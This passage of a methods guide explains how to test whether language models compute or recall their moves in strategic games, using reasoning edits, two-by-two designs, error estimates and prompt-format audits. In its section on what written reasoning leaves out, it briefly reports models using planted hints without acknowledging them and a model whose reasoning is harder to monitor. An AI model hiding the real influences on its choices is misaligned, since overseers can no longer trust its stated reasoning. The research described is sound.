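The experimenter should also try a change that leaves the best move the same, such as raising the estimate to 75 per cent. If the model folds then too, the edit may have confused it. Changing an intermediate result that appears only in the reasoning is a stricter test than changing a payoff stated in the prompt, which the model can easily check.

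This test requires access to the model's full reasoning. Hakimov and colleagues had to leave GPT-5 out of their analysis of reasoning because it doesn't return that text. With such a model, an experimenter could put an edited explanation in the prompt, but the model might treat it as someone else's advice. Open-weight models are better suited to the test because the experimenter can edit the reasoning in place.

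### Swapping in another game's reasoning

The most drastic edit replaces all the reasoning with text from a game that has a different best move. In the altered Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, cooperation always earns more. The experimenter could give a model this game, insert the reasoning that the model wrote for the original version, and ask for a move without letting the model write anything more first. If the model defects, it has followed the inserted text instead of the payoffs in the prompt, but if it cooperates, either the text didn't affect the move or the model detected that it didn't fit the game.

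The experimenter should remove the conclusion from the inserted text so that the model can't simply follow its recommendation. A model that habitually defects will also seem to follow the text, but inserting reasoning from the altered game into the original should reveal that habit. Text about the original dilemma may remind a model of the textbook answer, so two newly generated games would be better than two versions of a famous one.

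Inserting text may itself disturb the model. To measure this, the experimenter can insert reasoning that the model wrote in another run of the same game. If that reasoning led to the same conclusion, the model's move should stay the same. Swapping the reasoning is easier than inserting a single error because the experimenter doesn't have to find the decisive step, but for the same reason it can't show which step the model relies on.

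### What the written reasoning leaves out

A model's move can depend on both its written reasoning and influences that the reasoning doesn't mention. In tests published in 2025, reasoning models often used hints planted in the prompt without acknowledging them. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

In a strategic game, an experimenter can use the order of the options as the planted influence. Suppose reversing the order changes a model's move in 30 of 100 games, but its reasoning never mentions the order. The reasoning then leaves out something that affected the choice, even if editing it would also change the move. Some moves will change by chance, so the experimenter should also repeat each game in the original order to measure how often that happens.

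Reasoning that is hard to read can still contain a useful calculation. Hakimov and colleagues quote a passage in which the reasoning version of Llama mixes eight languages while deciding what to keep in the balloon. Many of the words make no sense together, but the model correctly adds an item of 520 to a load of 8,226 and finds that the total of 8,746 is within the limit of 8,770. An experimenter could change the numbers and the surrounding words separately to see which affects the proposal.

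## Combining the tests in one experiment

A model may play a new game badly because it has nothing to recall or because it can't reason enough before it moves. An experimenter can separate these explanations by varying both how familiar the game is and how much the model can reason in the same experiment. Testing extra reasoning only in the new game isn't enough, because it might help just as much in a game the model already knows.

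*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) proposes a version of the recall account that requires such a design to test. It argues that language models play classic games by retrieving and recombining material from their training text. It also argues that in games whose solutions are not in that text, models have to compute, and how well they play depends on how much reasoning they are allowed to do. If both claims are right, a larger reasoning budget should matter little in a familiar game and a lot in a new one.

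### Four combinations and their scores

The experimenter chooses a familiar game and an equally difficult new one. The model plays both games with written reasoning allowed and with it forbidden, which gives four combinations, or cells. The opponent follows a fixed strategy that the experimenter knows, so the best reply can be calculated. The score for each game is

score = (points earned − average for random play) / (average for the best reply − average for random play)

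Random play therefore averages 0 and the best reply averages 1, which puts games with different payoffs on the same scale. A single game's score can fall outside this range by chance, and a model that plays worse than random has a negative average.

The scores in this example are invented:

| | Reasoning forbidden | Reasoning allowed | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar game** | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
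| **New game** | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| **Advantage of familiarity** | 0.55 | 0.20 | |

Without written reasoning, familiarity adds 0.55. Reasoning adds 0.10 in the familiar game and 0.45 in the new one. The difference between these two gains, 0.35, is the interaction between reasoning and familiarity.

Suppose each cell contains 400 independent games and the scores have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of a cell's average, which indicates how far chance is likely to move it, is 1/√400 = 0.05. The interaction combines four such averages, so its standard error is

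√(4 × 0.05²) = 0.10

The 95 per cent interval for the interaction runs from about 0.15 to 0.55, so the interaction is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain of 0.10 in the familiar game is less certain, because its standard error is 0.07 and its interval, from −0.04 to 0.24, includes zero.

Detecting a small interaction takes far more games. The experimenter would need about 3,100 games per cell to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true interaction of 0.10. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a similar calculation for success rates.

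The interaction alone can't identify the account that fits best. The next table compares the invented example with two simpler patterns, also invented:

| Pattern | Familiar, forbidden | Familiar, allowed | New, forbidden | New, allowed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost pure recall | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| General world model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0 |
| The example above | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

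Recall and a general world model both give an interaction of zero, but the advantage of familiarity is 0.65 for recall and 0.05 for the world model. An experimenter who tested only the familiar game without reasoning would get 0.70 in all three cases.

The size of an interaction also depends on whether improvement is measured in absolute or percentage terms. In the chess study by Pleiss and colleagues, reasoning reduced the loss by more centipawns in unfamiliar positions, but by a smaller percentage. In the invented example, reasoning helps more in the new game on both scales. It closes just over half of the gap to perfect play there (0.45 of 0.85), compared with a third in the familiar game (0.10 of 0.30).

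The familiar game should leave room for improvement. Rada and Lisý (2026) found in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 played the matchstick game Nim perfectly and noughts and crosses almost perfectly, so extra reasoning could hardly raise their scores. In Connect Four, each model lost all ten games against a search program, so the win rate could stay at zero even if play improved. Scoring individual moves could reveal differences that don't show up in the win rate. Move scores wouldn't help in Nim or noughts and crosses, where almost every move was already optimal, so the experimenter would need a harder familiar game.

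### A published experiment of this kind

In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) varied both familiarity and reasoning when testing a small model, Qwen3-8B, on noughts and crosses and three variants. For each game, they fine-tuned copies of the model on solved boards, then tested them on 100 of those boards and 100 new ones, with and without written reasoning. They balanced the boards by the kind of move required, such as completing a line, blocking one or creating a fork, and left out boards where every legal move was equally good.

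Reasoning clearly improved accuracy only in ordinary noughts and crosses. In the three variants it made little difference or lowered accuracy. This is the opposite of the invented example, since reasoning helped most in the game that the model must have read most about before fine-tuning. The model may have used remembered advice about the ordinary game in its written reasoning, or the variants may have been too hard for a model of this size. We can't distinguish these explanations from this experiment because the four games are not matched for difficulty.

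The comparison between trained and new boards is better controlled because Sha and colleagues also tested the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on either set. Any gap in its accuracy between the two sets reflects a difference in difficulty, and the experimenter can subtract that gap from the one for the fine-tuned copies. Training data for commercial models is rarely public, so this check is usually possible only when the experimenter does the fine-tuning.

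### What the four scores leave open

In the invented example, the score of 0.60 in the new game doesn't show how the model got its answers. It may have remembered a procedure, such as backward induction, and applied it in writing. Or the words it wrote may not have mattered, and it may have used the extra forward passes for computation that doesn't appear in the text. The score of 0.70 in the familiar game without writing is also ambiguous, because the model could have recalled the answer or computed it internally.

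Editing an intermediate result in the model's written reasoning can show whether the model computes its move in the text. If the move doesn't change to match the edit, and filler of the same length raises the score as much as real reasoning does, the better explanation is that the model computes the move without writing out the steps.

When the model writes nothing before its move, the experimenter has to try to change its prediction of the position after the opponent's reply by intervening on its activations. If the model then picks a move that suits the altered prediction, it was looking ahead. If the intervention has no effect, that is weaker evidence that the model wasn't looking ahead, because the experimenter may have failed to find the prediction.

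Neither intervention shows whether the model remembered its procedure, so the experimenter also needs a game in which the remembered procedure fails. In Isolation, the game on a line of 13 squares, the first player can take the middle square and then mirror every move. If a new rule forbids anyone to claim square 3, the first player can't mirror a claim on square 11. The experimenter can solve this small game by computer and test the model in positions where another move wins. A model that can only mirror will fail there. A model could still succeed by using a more general remembered method, such as checking every continuation. But carrying out such a search correctly in a new game counts as reasoning under the definition that Nwadike and colleagues use, wherever the model learned the method.

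With a closed model, the experimenter can't change the activations and often can't see the full reasoning. Several behavioural tests remain:

- Run the four cells with the provider's reasoning settings and record how many tokens the model uses in each. A model told to answer with only a move may still reason out of sight.
- Supply the state, the beliefs or the value of each move, as in the repair test, and see which of them improves play.
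- Compare play after different histories that lead to the same position.
- Use a new game in which the familiar procedure loses points.

Shadarevian and colleagues ran a test of the second kind by adding the opponent's program to the rulebook of a generated card game. This raised GPT-5.4's margin by 0.87 chips per game (95 per cent interval 0.27 to 1.53). The result shows that GPT-5.4 can use a description of its opponent, but it doesn't show whether the model does so in writing or internally.

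A closed model's scores support a narrower conclusion. If they matched the invented example, the experimenter could conclude that the model's play in new games depends on the reasoning setting, but not that it works out its moves in the explanation it displays. The experimenter could run the same design on an open-weight model and add the interventions, though the two models might reach the same scores in different ways.

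### Checks to make first

**Rule comprehension.** The experimenter should test whether the model can apply the rules before scoring its moves. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), models had to work out the state of a game after five moves, including in games with disguised descriptions. In disguised chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers scored 0.915 out of 1 for similarity to the true states, but its success rate was only 10 per cent. The test should require the whole state to be right, because even a mostly correct board can make a good move look illegal. The experimenter should also run the test with reasoning forbidden, because a model may understand the rules only when it can write out its reasoning.

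**Difficulty.** A disguised game has the same positions and winning moves as the original. Rada and Lisý disguised noughts and crosses as a game in which players take turns claiming numbers from 6 to 14, and the first to hold three numbers adding up to 30 is the winner. Of six models, two played noticeably worse than in the ordinary game, three played slightly better and one played equally well. But some models recognised the original game despite the disguise. In summaries of their reasoning, GPT-5 nano named it 42 per cent of the time and GPT-OSS 54 per cent. A model may also recognise a game without naming it, so the true rates may be higher.

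A disguise can also create an interaction by itself. The models in this study wrote more per move as the disguises became harder, probably because they had to translate the position. Forbidding writing could therefore hurt play more in the disguised game, even if the model has no memory of the original.

A model is less likely to have seen a generated game before, but it is harder to match such a game to the familiar one for difficulty. One way to check the match is to run a search program that has no stored knowledge of either game and looks a fixed number of moves ahead. If the program looks two moves ahead and scores 0.5 in the familiar game but 0.2 in the new one, the games are not matched, and part of any advantage the model has in the familiar game comes from the difference in difficulty. The experimenter can generate more games until the program's scores in the new and familiar games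 agree at several search depths.

**Clustered errors.** The standard error of 0.10 in the example assumes 1,600 independent games. If each cell instead contains 40 positions, played ten times each, and scores from the same position have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large. The standard error of the interaction then rises to 0.19, and the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.03 to 0.73, which includes zero.

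The remedy is to calculate the standard error from whole positions or whole games. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the equivalent for questions asked in several wordings, by resampling whole questions rather than individual wordings. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 per cent too small. If that were true in the invented example, the correct standard error would be between 0.17 and 0.25, and the interaction would be only 1.4 to 2.1 standard errors from zero.

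Repeated runs may add even less information when the model reasons. Sha and colleagues found that reasoning made the model's choice of move less varied in 21 of 24 comparisons, often without making it more accurate. If a model always gives the same answer to a position, ten runs provide no more information than one. Testing a claim about new games in general also requires many new games, because 400 matches of a single game mostly show how the model plays that game.

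The experimenter can recover some precision in the two-by-two design by using the same deals or positions with reasoning allowed and with reasoning forbidden. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the interaction falls from 0.10 to 0.07. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for these paired comparisons, including when the questions are clustered.

Before running the experiment, the researchers should write down what each account predicts, how large a difference has to be to matter and which comparisons they will make. Otherwise, they can fit an explanation to almost any set of four scores. With 20 independent comparisons and the usual 5 per cent threshold, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look significant even if there are no real differences.

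A prediction that two scores will be equal needs its own criterion, because an experiment may find no difference only because it was too small. Suppose the researchers decide in advance to treat a familiarity advantage of less than 0.15 as negligible. In the world-model pattern, the advantage is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.07, so the 90 per cent interval usually used for this kind of test runs from −0.07 to 0.17. Because the interval extends above 0.15, even this pattern would not confirm the prediction with 400 games per cell.

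Running one cell twice with nothing changed is also worthwhile. The two averages should be close, and a large gap suggests a problem with the software, the model's settings or the error estimate.

### How the prompt format changes the results

In May 2026, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, reported how much the presentation of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma affects play. The game had ten rounds and the textbook payoffs. Models played against four fixed strategies and against copies of themselves, with 30 runs per condition. The researchers varied three parts of the prompt:

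- The *persona* told the model to maximise its long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit in its opponent's play. It appeared as prose, bullet points or a table.
- The *framing* described the game in standard terms, in moral terms or in terms of risk.
- The *memory format* presented earlier rounds as a table or in sentences, with or without summary statistics.

Changing the persona from prose to bullet points lowered cooperation between two copies of GPT-5.2 by 76 percentage points. The drop was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing the framing usually had a smaller effect, and changing the memory format had little effect.

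The same team published a follow-up in October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, which corrects for multiple comparisons. For each part, the table gives the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two versions when two copies play each other. Asterisks mark differences that are not statistically significant.

| Model | Persona format | Framing | Memory format |
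|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0* | 13.8* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0* |

DeepSeek's figure for persona format is higher than in May because its largest difference is between prose and the table, not between prose and bullet points.

Some of these changes go beyond presentation. The prose persona combines gaining an advantage with staying competitive, while the bulleted version gives competitiveness its own line, which may make it more prominent. The risk framing describes cooperation as the safer choice, although a cooperator can end up with 0 points and a defector always gets at least 1. Replies that were still unreadable after one retry also counted as defections, so a format that produced more of them would make a model seem less cooperative. Even so, a researcher could easily have picked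 any of the three personas without expecting the choice to affect the results.

Against an opponent that always cooperates, a player earns 3 points per round by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with prose, so it must have almost always defected with the table and almost always cooperated with prose. Random play would earn 4 points. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best reply scores 1, the model scores about 1 with the table and −1 with prose. That difference is almost six times the interaction in the invented example.

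The choice of opponent can hide such an effect. Against the four fixed strategies, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate differed by an average of 59 percentage points between the prose and table prompts. When two copies of the model played each other, the difference was only 1 point. An experimenter should therefore test the effect of prompt format with the same opponents as in the main experiment.

If the familiar game came with a prose prompt and the new game with a bulleted rulebook, an effect of format could be mistaken for an advantage of familiarity. The experimenter should write several versions of the prompt, use each in all four cells and calculate the interaction separately for each version. Interactions of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 would support a general claim. Interactions of 0.60, 0.45 and 0.00 have the same average, but one version shows no effect, so the claim would have to be limited to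 the formats in which it holds. Each model needs its own check because sensitivity to format differs so much between models.

### Questions to ask about a published claim

1. Is the claim about how well the model plays, or about how it chooses its moves? A score alone supports only the first.
2. How many points would the remembered answer or procedure lose in the new game?
3. Are the familiar and new games equally hard for a player that has no memory of either?
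4. Could the model apply the rules correctly under the same reasoning setting?
5. What could the model still write, or compute out of sight, when the researchers "switched off" reasoning?
6. How many different games or positions did the researchers use, and do the error bars allow for repeated runs?
7. Does the result hold with other prompt formats, opponents and models?
8. Did the researchers change an internal state or a written step, and did the move change in the way they had predicted?
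9. What result would have counted against the claim, and did the researchers say so beforehand?
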